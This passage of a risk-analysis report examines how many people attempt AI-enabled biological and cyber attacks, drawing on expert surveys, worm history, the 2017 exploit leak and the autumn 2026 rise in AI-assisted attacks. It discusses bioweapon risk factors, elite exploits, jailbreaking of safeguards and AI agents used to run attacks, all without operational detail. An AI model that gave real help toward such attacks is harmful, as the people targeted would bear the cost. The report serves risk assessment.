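The result also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. If five experts put the number of crews at 5, 8, 10, 40 and 500, the median is 10, the geometric mean is 24 and the ordinary mean is 113. Changing the highest answer to 50 or 50,000 would leave the median at 10, but the ordinary mean depends almost entirely on that answer.

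Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried the protocol in a two-hour workshop on whether a criminal group could create working malware. They told the experts that the chance was 25% without AI. The experts raised it to 30–35% with the language models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks they were shown from a hacking test. Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question. The organisers learned from conversations after the workshop that two experts had misread the question, so they excluded those experts' answers.

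### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The largest survey on AI and biological weapons comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change under various conditions:

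| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Oddly, a high test score raised the estimate more than a real ability to help half of non-experts make a virus. The gap is small, but it suggests that these medians are too imprecise to rank the two conditions.

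The safeguards that the Forecasting Research Institute describes include a requirement to keep the weights of the most advanced models closed. The experts judged this requirement together with protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), so their answers don't show how much of the reduction they attributed to closed weights alone.

Most experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that their median estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different group about 2028, the median was still 0.3%, even though the new question also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the second group thought the test less important, or perhaps people react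 more strongly to a hypothetical result than to a real one.

The institute's summary of the first survey gives a margin of error for the median, which doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. For the later survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a quarter of the 77 respondents put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The middle half of the answers therefore spans a factor of 200.

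None of these percentages is an attempt rate. "Human-caused" in the later survey includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. If half of the 0.3% came from attacks and one attempt in ten caused an epidemic, there would be 0.015 attempts a year. If one attempt in 1,000 did, there would be 1.5 a year. Respondents who agree on the chance of an epidemic could therefore differ by a factor of 100 on the number of attempts.

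### Checking the forecasters against a laboratory trial

The later survey took place while the non-profit Active Site was running a trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had the language models of mid-2025. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks:

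| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, and the virologists were furthest off, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. The difference between the trial's two groups of novices wasn't statistically significant either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the trial, estimates that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore still plausible, and the trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

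The first group of specialists underestimated how quickly AI would do well on a written test, and the second overestimated how much AI would help a beginner with laboratory work.

After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second time lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also became much less spread out, but this is weak evidence that they became more accurate, because respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results.

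Parry and colleagues also scored the respondents on 12 questions about the trial. The 15 most accurate still disagreed widely about the chance of an outbreak. In the first survey, their median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range. This suggests that the disagreement among all respondents did not come mainly from poor forecasters. Skill at predicting laboratory results seems to do little to narrow estimates of outbreak risk, perhaps because that risk also depends on how many people would want to cause an outbreak.

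### Asking directly about attackers

Righetti had six specialists and five superforecasters estimate every factor in the biological model, including the number of people in each group and how often they would attempt an attack. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it and paid each specialist $1,000 and each superforecaster $400.

The specialists' median estimate of the number of people able to make a virus was 75,000, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 238,000, close to Righetti's estimate of 89,000. For attempts by science graduates, the superforecasters' interval was 0.01 to 1 per million people per year, with both bounds about three times Righetti's. However, the reviewers had first read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning. Righetti acknowledges that this could have anchored their estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would have been.

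The reviewers disagreed more with Righetti about the effect of AI. For a model that helps ten more in every hundred science graduates make a virus, and also helps with planning, the reviewers' median estimate of the number of capable people rose to 350,000, while Righetti's rose to 981,000.

They also disagreed with one another so much that some of their 90% intervals didn't overlap. Righetti summarises each group with the median of its low ends and the median of its high ends, which can hide such disagreement. For example, if three people gave attempt rates of 0.001–0.01, 0.02–0.1 and 0.5–5 per million, the summary would be 0.02–0.1, which is the middle person's range and excludes everything the other two consider likely.

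### SaferAI's panel and its simulated experts

Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how improvements in AI would change the numbers in the ransomware model whose baseline is ten crews making 200 attempts each. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These nine followed the IDEA protocol and estimated each factor for AI models able to solve progressively harder hacking tasks.

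The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of crews or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If the baseline probability is 60%, an expert can raise it by at most 40 percentage points, but one expert could predict 12 crews and another 300.

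Some answers also suggested that experts had lost track of the question. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues expected experts to give wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

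To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues run the model many times, each time using only the numbers from one expert picked at random. This avoids an error that comes from averaging each factor separately. If one expert expects 10 crews to make 400 attempts each and another expects 40 crews to make 100 each, both expect 4,000 attempts in total. Multiplying the average number of crews (25) by the average number of attempts per crew (250) would instead give 6,250.

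The process took each expert weeks or months, even for one scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two sets of estimates, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These errors compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the numbers of actors, attempts and dollars per attack are all 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

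The five simulated experts' answers were also closer together than the humans' answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found the same tendency in estimates of existential risk. The middle 90% of language models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human experts' estimates didn't cluster in this way. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

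### Volume uplift

Murray and colleagues call the growth in the total number of attacks "volume uplift", and define it as:

V = (N₁ × a₁) / (N₀ × a₀)

N is the number of actors and a is the number of attempts per actor, as in the formula for yearly harm, with subscript 1 for with AI and 0 for without it. If AI raised the ransomware baseline to 15 crews making 240 attempts each, attacks would rise from 2,000 to 3,600, a volume uplift (V) of 1.8. V would also be 1.8 if there were 18 crews still making 200 attempts each, so we can't tell from V alone whether AI has drawn in new attackers or sped up existing ones.

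In most scenarios, the modeled number of attacks rises with AI. The largest increases are in phishing by amateurs (OC1) and data theft by individual professionals (OC2). For espionage by the most capable states (OC5), the modeled number falls with the AI of late 2025.

Murray and colleagues also calculate how much each of the four factors contributes to the change in harm. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its change divided by the logarithm of the total change. If AI multiplies the number of crews by 1.5, attempts per crew by 1.2, the success rate by 1.4 and the damage by 1.3, harm rises 3.276-fold. Attempts per crew then account for ln 1.2 / ln 3.276, or 15% of the change, and the number of crews accounts for 34%.

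Attempts per actor were not the largest contributor in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract more police attention and that attackers lack the infrastructure to launch them. Both explanations are reasonable, but the result depends largely on the simulated experts, who gave lower quantities than humans did in the one scenario where Murray and colleagues could check. Treating attempts per actor as fixed on this evidence would be risky.

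Some of the decreases may also come from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. The baseline of ten ransomware crews, for example, has an average of about 18 because of its long upper tail. If a simulated expert answered "ten, give or take five", the average would drop to about ten, and the model would show 44% fewer crews even though the expert hadn't predicted a decline.

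### Older forecasts of attacks

In 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, published a survey of weapons experts. Righetti reports that the experts put the chance of a CBRN attack in the next five years at 50%.

Whether insurgents in Iraq attacked with weapons of mass destruction depends on the definition. They set off several bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007, which were chemical attacks but not the catastrophe that many people associate with the term. Biological attacks remained rare and small. Righetti cites research by Tin and colleagues that found nine deaths from bioterrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001.

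Even under a strict definition by which no attack occurred, five quiet years would be weak evidence against the forecast, because they would be only 1.9 times as likely if the true chance had been 5% instead of 50%. Two quiet decades would suggest more strongly that the forecast rate was too high, since a 50% chance every five years implies a 1 in 16 chance of no attack in 20 years. Warnings can also lead governments to strengthen their defences, so the lack of an attack may partly be a result of the forecast.

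The epidemic forecasts are much harder to check because the probabilities are so low. If one expert says 0.3% a year and another says 1.5%, about 190 years would have to pass without an epidemic before that record was ten times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

The US Department of Homeland Security used expert judgement on a larger scale in its bioterrorism risk assessment. The assessment broke an attack into steps and assigned probabilities to the attackers' choices, such as which agent to use. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, objected that attackers adapt to defences, so their choices can't have fixed probabilities.

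An invented example shows how large the error can be. Attackers choose method A 80% of the time and succeed in 50% of those attempts, and choose method B 20% of the time and succeed in 40%. Overall, 48% of attempts succeed. A new defence then cuts method A's success rate to 10%. The overall rate falls to 16% if attackers keep choosing each method as often as before, but only to 40% if they all switch to B. Some attackers may also give up, which would reduce the number of attempts. The small number of deaths since 2008 can't show who was right, because few attempts, many failed attempts or effective defences could each explain it.

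### Whether such numbers are worth having

The main argument for elicitation is that a developer has to decide whether to release a model's weights even when there are no data. Releasing them without an estimate assumes that attempts are rare enough, but nobody can examine that assumption. Righetti cites a paper by Aven and Renn that calls expert judgement "the main source for reducing epistemic uncertainty" (uncertainty due to lack of knowledge) about terrorism. Numbers are also less ambiguous than words, since two officials may both call an attack "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other 0.005%.

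Critics reply that asking more people doesn't create information, because most specialists have read the same few databases and case studies and their errors are probably related. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 46 experts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Readers can also mistake a median of 0.3% for a measurement, especially when it is quoted without the range. Structured models don't remove the problem. Righetti notes that Bunn and Mueller reached vastly different conclusions using similar models of nuclear terrorism.

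This criticism is weaker if the people surveyed know something about attackers that isn't in the public record. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its experts from molecular biology laboratories, a synthetic biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. These experts probably know how hard it is to make a virus, but they have no obvious advantage in judging how many people want to make one. Investigators who have followed hundreds of suspects would be better placed to estimate attempt rates. A survey could ask biologists only about success in the laboratory and investigators only about attempts, then combine their answers in the risk formula.

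## How attempts change when a capability becomes widely available

An attempt rate estimated from past cases shows how often people tried when the attack was as hard as it was then. People seldom spend months on something they think is impossible. A model that makes an attack easier may therefore increase the number of people who try, as well as the share who succeed. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

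A₁ / A₀ = (p₁ / p₀)^e

Here A is the number of attempts and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, with subscript 0 for before the change and 1 for after. The exponent e measures how strongly the number of attempts responds to the chance of success. If that chance rises tenfold, successes rise tenfold when e is 0 and a hundredfold when e is 1. When e is −1, attempts fall to a tenth and successes stay the same. This would happen with a ransomware crew that stops each year after collecting twelve ransoms.

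The biological estimate implies values for e, though Righetti doesn't use this formula. People with laboratory doctorates are 20 times as likely as science graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try, which gives an e of about 0.77. Science graduates are 20 times as likely to succeed as everyone else and three times as likely to try, which gives 0.37. If AI raised graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%, these values would imply 2.4 to 6.3 times as many attempts, whereas an analyst who keeps the attempt rate fixed assumes that e is zero. These values are only a rough guide because the groups differ in more than their chance of success.

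### When individuals released worms

Computer worms are a useful test because releasing a damaging one became much harder and then, for a few months, easier again. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Its history comes from a list by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, which has 17 worms that each hit many companies and, according to at least one public source, caused more than $800 million in damage.

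| Period | Individuals, certain or probable | Organised groups | States | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2005–2008 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2009–2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2018–2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halstead and Righetti think individuals stopped appearing on the list because security improved. From 2003 Microsoft filtered email more strictly and issued regular updates, and in 2004 it made automatic updating the default, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. A study they cite found that the average piece of malware took about one person-month to write in 2000 and ten person-months in 2018. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took two person-weeks to write.

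An analyst who looked only at the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 would find no major worms by individuals, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.18 a year. Yet Halstead and Righetti estimate that between 1998 and 2005 low-skilled attackers released a destructive worm every 0.7 to 1.5 years, or about 0.7 to 1.4 a year. The upper limit is about a quarter of the lowest earlier rate because the rule doesn't account for changes in how hard the attack is.

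Halstead and Righetti distrust the list's damage figures, some of which come from consultancies that benefited from high estimates. The list also includes only worms that spread widely, which is a bigger problem for estimating attempts. Individuals may have kept writing worms after 2004 that failed to spread, in which case the success rate fell while the attempt rate hardly changed. The history is therefore good evidence that many people were willing to release worms, but weak evidence that attempts depend on the chance of success.

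Only two of the 13 worms from 1999 to 2004 damaged data. Halstead and Righetti infer from the other 11 that some people would release a destructive worm if they could. This inference seems reasonable for people who wanted chaos or attention, but less so for those who wanted money.

### The leak of April 2017

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The tools included several exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works on more than 10 million systems, gives the attacker extensive control and doesn't need the victim to do anything. The agency's analysts had reportedly spent nearly a year on the best known of the leaked exploits, which anyone could now download.

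North Korea's WannaCry worm appeared 28 days after the leak, and Russia's NotPetya appeared 74 days after it. They were the first major worms in eight years. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

However, neither state began its attempt because of the public leak. Russian hackers started work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the tools by February. Security researchers found an early version of WannaCry in February too, though it couldn't yet spread. If a month of work counts as an attempt, both were under way before the leak. The leak mainly made them more likely to succeed.

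The leak may not have increased the number of capable states either. Halstead and Righetti consider it possible that Russia, North Korea or both already had comparable exploits but were saving them for spying. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, so the leaked exploits would soon lose their value and a state gave up little by using them. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably have built its own, but are less sure about North Korea.

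The other worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the tools. It was designed to do no damage, and its developer shut it down within weeks because of press attention. Nobody knows how skilled that developer was. The leak therefore produced at most one identifiable new worm writer, although newcomers may have used the tools in smaller attacks that aren't on the list.

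Leaks of ransomware source code are harder to interpret. Suppose twelve new groups use leaked code within a year. If nine of them are run by former affiliates who no longer need to rent software, the leak has drawn in only three groups of new attackers. An analyst would also have to subtract the groups that would have appeared without the leak, and Black Kite recorded 61 new ransomware groups in a single year.

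### How many are able and how many are willing

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers by the highest of RAND's five levels they can operate at, and count each state as one actor. They estimate the number of actors from a small survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. The last three columns show their own estimate, the median expert's and the median superforecaster's.

| Highest level | Number of actors | Could build an elite exploit | Could do the rest of the work | At least one would attack if able |
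|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyists | About 1 million | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% | 99 / 90 / 99% |
| OC2, individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% | 85 / 85 / 99% |
| OC3, organised groups | 100–1,000 | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% | 4 / 60 / 90% |
| OC4, some leading cyber states | 10–50 | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% | 4 / 57 / 18% |
| OC5, the most capable states | About 5 | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% | 3 / 35 / 5% |

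The two middle columns give the chance that a randomly chosen actor could do the task with a year of effort. "The rest of the work" means turning an exploit the actor already has into a worm that damages data. The last column gives the chance that, within a year, at least one actor at that level would release such a worm if able to.

The largest disagreement is about organised groups. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that one would attack at 4%, because criminal groups were very likely capable between 1998 and 2008 but never released a worm that they expected to cause country-scale destruction. The median superforecaster put it at 90%. Only four experts answered these questions, so one different answer could noticeably change the expert median.

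The last column gives little information about the number of attempts, because a chance near 100% is compatible with five willing hobbyists or 5,000. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that including the number of actors as a separate factor might have been better. They also model only the first major attack of the year, because that attack could prompt better defences or imitators.

If professionals act independently, an 85% chance that at least one of 10,000 to 100,000 would attack implies a rough rate of 19 to 190 willing people per million per year. Righetti's rate for science graduates who would try to make a virus is 0.03 per million, roughly 600 to 6,000 times lower. Both rates are based on judgement, but a large gap is plausible because people can release a worm for attention or money without wanting to kill anyone.

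The model multiplies the chance that actors are able by the chance that at least one is willing. This treats everyone at a level as equally capable, which could understate the risk when AI helps only some of them. If a quarter of professionals could build an elite exploit, the model multiplies 25% by the 85% chance that at least one professional is willing, which gives 21%. But if willing people are spread evenly among the professionals, the chance that the capable quarter includes at least one willing person is 1 − 0.15^0.25, or 38%. Both figures leave out the rest of the work on the worm.

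### What the respondents expected

The survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, had 21 respondents in its first wave in mid-2025 and 17 in its second that winter. Halstead and Righetti asked them to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build elite exploits within three months. They assumed the model had open weights and no safeguards, though the median respondents expected stricter release policies to reduce the risk.

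| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, with AI help | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the baseline chance | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms in 2026, before → after | $15 billion → $67 billion | $10 billion → $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti summarise the result as a two- to fivefold increase in expected damage. They consider the baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible, because damage from WannaCry and NotPetya averages less than $1 billion a year since 2009. Applying the same increase to that historical average would add roughly $0.6 billion to $2.6 billion a year, whereas the medians imply an extra $23 billion to $52 billion. The ratio may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, but people who overestimate the baseline could misjudge the ratio too.

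The answers also don't show how much of the increase comes from new attackers. Some respondents pointed to the large number of moderately skilled hackers and their lack of restraint, while others thought the same AI would strengthen groups and states.

In the report's summary, the median expert respondent expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, while the main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI had reached it by mid-2026, but they say both forecasts now look conservative. In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced working exploits 181 times from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

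None of the exploits Anthropic described met every condition for an elite exploit, and expert teams with large computing budgets produced them. But Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an open-weight Mythos without safeguards would have reached their threshold, and models have improved since. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software, so the preview couldn't show how many people would misuse the model if anyone could download it.

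Attackers may not need elite exploits. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) describes a prototype from the University of Toronto that uses AI to target known flaws and spread without human help. It ran only on a test network, so it is evidence that the capability exists but not of how often attackers try to use it. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that use AI to change their own code after release, so their estimates could miss one way the barrier to attacks is falling.

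### Attackers who already use AI

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack by an AI agent, which it called JadePuffer. One of its specialists said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). But an analyst at another company, Expel, said that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that it encrypted the data in a way that prevented recovery. The attacker may have had no way to get paid, even though the victim lost data. If unskilled attackers often make such mistakes, tracing ransom payments will miss much of the damage they do.

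AI companies can see some attackers earlier than the police because they monitor accounts on their own services. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes from Anthropic's reports that lack of skill now stops fewer people from carrying out a complete attack. This suggests that the pool of capable attackers is growing, but it doesn't give a number.

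An AI company could publish the number of accounts it bans for cyberattacks per million users. This figure would resemble an attempt rate, but it would depend heavily on how well the company detects attackers. If 2,000 accounts plan attacks each year and the detection rate rises from 5% to 15%, bans rise from 100 to 300 without any new attackers. One person can also open many accounts, and people who switch to an open-weight model disappear from the data.

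Disclosures could still change experts' estimates. Halstead and Righetti ran their second wave partly so that respondents could consider an Anthropic report on misuse. But they also extended the period in the questions from three months to twelve, so we can't tell how much of any difference between the waves came from the disclosure.

### The rise in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. Software companies then fixed flaws at a record rate, but attacks had not risen comparably by 22 September, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that experts still hadn't seen a comparable rise on 3 November. Three weeks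 later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

The rise may have taken two months to become visible. The statements may also measure different things, since AI-assisted attacks can increase without a similar increase in all attacks if existing attackers switch to AI tools.

Existing attackers probably account for at least part of the rise in AI-driven attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributes the rise to software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Developers made it for security testing, and attackers combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools. The NCSC says the tools exploit no new kinds of weakness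 and mainly let attackers work faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. Each actor would therefore make more attempts, though lower costs could also attract newcomers.

The NCSC also says the tools are noisy and so easy to detect, which could exaggerate the rise. Suppose defenders notice 20% of ordinary attacks and 60% of attacks with these tools. If attackers make 1,000 attacks and all switch to the tools, the recorded number rises from 200 to 600 while the true number stays at 1,000.

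Japan has more precise figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That pace would produce about 1,600 reports a month, at least eight times the spring rate. Better detection alone seems unlikely to explain the increase. However, the figures count successful breaches, and one break-in at a company that stores data for many others could lead to many reports. They don't show how many attackers were responsible or how many attempts failed.

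Surveys of victims are less convincing. CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks* reports that 25% of 500 IT decision-makers polled said their organisation had experienced an AI-driven attack, up from 12% in 2025. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and may be more likely to suspect it after months of news coverage.

### Telling new attackers from busier ones

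Suppose 100 crews each make 20 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time. Attempts could double in two ways:

| | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| The same crews try twice as often | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| 1,000 newcomers each try twice and succeed 1% of the time | 4,000 | 220 | 5.5% |

The volume uplift is 2 in both cases, but the newcomers add far fewer successes. A falling success rate is therefore one sign of new, less skilled attackers, although better defences would also lower it. Police could provide stronger evidence by publishing the share of suspects with no earlier links to cybercrime, or by comparing the people in seized chat logs with those in older cases.

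The distinction between experienced crews and beginners also matters for forecasts. Experienced crews may soon have as many victims as they can negotiate with, while beginners who fail now could become much more dangerous when the next model comes out.

### Capabilities that few people used

The strongest evidence against a surge in attempts also comes from the 2017 leak. Roughly a million hobbyists and tens of thousands of professionals could download the tools, but no known individual or criminal group released a major worm with them. Halstead and Righetti suggest that most lacked the skill to build the rest of the attack and had only about three months before most computers were patched. Organised groups may also have been unwilling to release a worm. If skill and time were the main obstacles, a model that helps with the whole attack could have a very different effect from a leaked exploit.

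Some groups that could have launched a major attack chose not to. In 2008 a criminal group infected about 10 million computers with the Conficker worm, but never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. Attackers also have a financial reason to avoid destructive worms. WannaCry collected about $250,000 in ransoms, while North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. Someone who builds an elite exploit can also sell it to a broker for $1 million to $7 million. AI could remove the option of selling, because the price would collapse if many people could build such exploits.

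States have been cautious too. Russia hasn't released another major worm since NotPetya, which also damaged Russian companies. For states and profit-seeking groups, a new capability may therefore lead to more spying or theft but not more worms.

Laboratory equipment and methods in biology have become simpler since the 1990s, yet Righetti finds only 13 recorded individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin. This is some evidence that few people want to cause an epidemic, and it makes a surge in attempts on the scale of the early computer worms look unlikely.

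But the barrier in biology may not have fallen far enough to test whether wider access leads to more attempts. Nearly all the novices in Active Site's trial failed to complete the core laboratory tasks, even with AI. There would be few attempts if hardly anyone wanted to start an epidemic, but also if some people did and correctly judged that they couldn't. Some recent plots may also not be publicly known yet.

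Interviews and court records could help show whether biological attacks are rare because they are difficult or because few attackers are interested in them. If many people who attacked with guns or bombs had first looked into biological weapons and given up because they were too difficult, biological attempts would probably rise once AI made them easier. If almost none had considered biological weapons, the low rate would be more likely to last.

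## What uncertain counts do to an open-weight release analysis

Interviews and court records of that kind would take years to collect. A developer has to decide whether to release its model's weights long before then, so it has to use attempt rates that could be ten or a hundred times too high or too low. How much this matters depends on which number is wrong, and on whether the developer wants to know how dangerous the model is or only which way of releasing it is safer.

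### How errors combine

To get from the chance of a biological attack to a number of deaths, Righetti adds two factors. One is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths (about 20%), and the other is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic (2.5 million). Because the six factors multiply, their errors do too, and the easiest way to compare the errors is to count factors of ten. An interval from 5% to 50% spans one factor of ten, and an interval from 0.03 to 3 spans two. The intervals for people with laboratory doctorates are as follows:

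| Factor | 90% interval | Width in factors of ten | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40,000–400,000 | 1.0 | 9.5% |
| Success in the laboratory | 5–50% | 1.0 | 9.5% |
| Overcoming practical obstacles | 40–100% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| Willingness, per million per year | 0.03–3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 10–40% | 0.6 | 3.4% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 2.0 | 38% |

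If the errors are independent and log-normal, the widths combine in the same way as the ranges for ransomware crews did:

√(1² + 1² + 0.4² + 2² + 0.6² + 2²) ≈ 3.2

The top of the 90% interval for yearly deaths caused by this group is therefore about 1,750 times the bottom, a span of about 3.2 orders of magnitude. Each factor's share of the variance is its squared width divided by the sum of all the squared widths, so a factor twice as wide as another contributes four times as much.

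Knowing the number of biologists exactly would shrink Righetti's range only from 1,750-fold to about 1,200-fold, while knowing their willingness exactly would shrink it to about 360-fold. Degree statistics are the best data in the estimate, but improving them would narrow the range very little.

Better counts of attackers also can't reduce the uncertainty about deaths, which Righetti estimates from natural epidemics. Most of the methods Righetti compares give an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4 to 1.1 million.

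The table probably understates the uncertainty in one factor, the chance of an epidemic. Righetti's estimate of 20% is rounded up from 16%, the product of a 40% chance that some known virus would cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right virus and an 80% chance that it then spreads. But when Righetti surveyed specialists and forecasters on the first of these, their answers fell into a low cluster and a high one. If no known virus would work, the risk from this kind of attack is close to zero however many people try. If one would, the chance of an epidemic is 40%. An interval of 10–40% leaves out the first case and includes the second only at its upper limit.

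The errors may also be linked, because someone who thinks viruses are easy to make may also expect more people to try. If the errors in the estimates of laboratory success and willingness had a correlation of 0.5, the total width would rise from 3.2 to 3.5 factors of ten.

Righetti's own simulation of all three groups gives 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, only a 240-fold range. Some narrowing makes sense, because errors in different groups partly cancel when the groups are added. But combining Righetti's published interval for the chance of an attack (0.1–8%) with the widths of the last two factors gives roughly a 670-fold range, so the 240-fold range looks too narrow. The 11 reviewers' median ranges also widen along the chain, from about 10-fold for the number of capable people to about 100-fold for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000-fold for deaths.

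Murray and colleagues find a different pattern in their nine cyber models, where all four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty in total harm. One reason is that ordinary cybercrime leaves some evidence about every factor, while nobody has observed a deliberate epidemic. They also use a different measure, which is how far the whole distribution of harm shifts when they learn one factor. For small contributions, this shift grows roughly in proportion to the width of the factor's range, while variance grows with the square of the width, so their measure makes the factors look more equal. In the ransomware baseline, the number of crews matters almost four times as much as the number of attempts by the variance measure, because the range for crews (1 to 40) spans 1.6 orders of magnitude and the range for attempts (75 to 500) spans 0.8.

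### Ratios and absolute limits

If Righetti's attempt rates are ten times too high for every group, the estimated risks with and without AI are both ten times too high, but the ratio between them is correct. A developer that only wants to know whether a safeguard would halve the risk can ignore this error.

An open-weight release analysis can't ignore error in the attacker counts when it compares the risk with a fixed limit. Righetti estimates that a model which helps ten more in every hundred science graduates make a virus, and also helps with planning, would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti takes from a US government agency, the extra 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion. If willingness to attack is ten times lower or higher in every group, the risk still rises sevenfold, but the increase is 1,200 deaths ($10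 billion) in the lower case and 120,000 deaths ($1 trillion) in the higher one.

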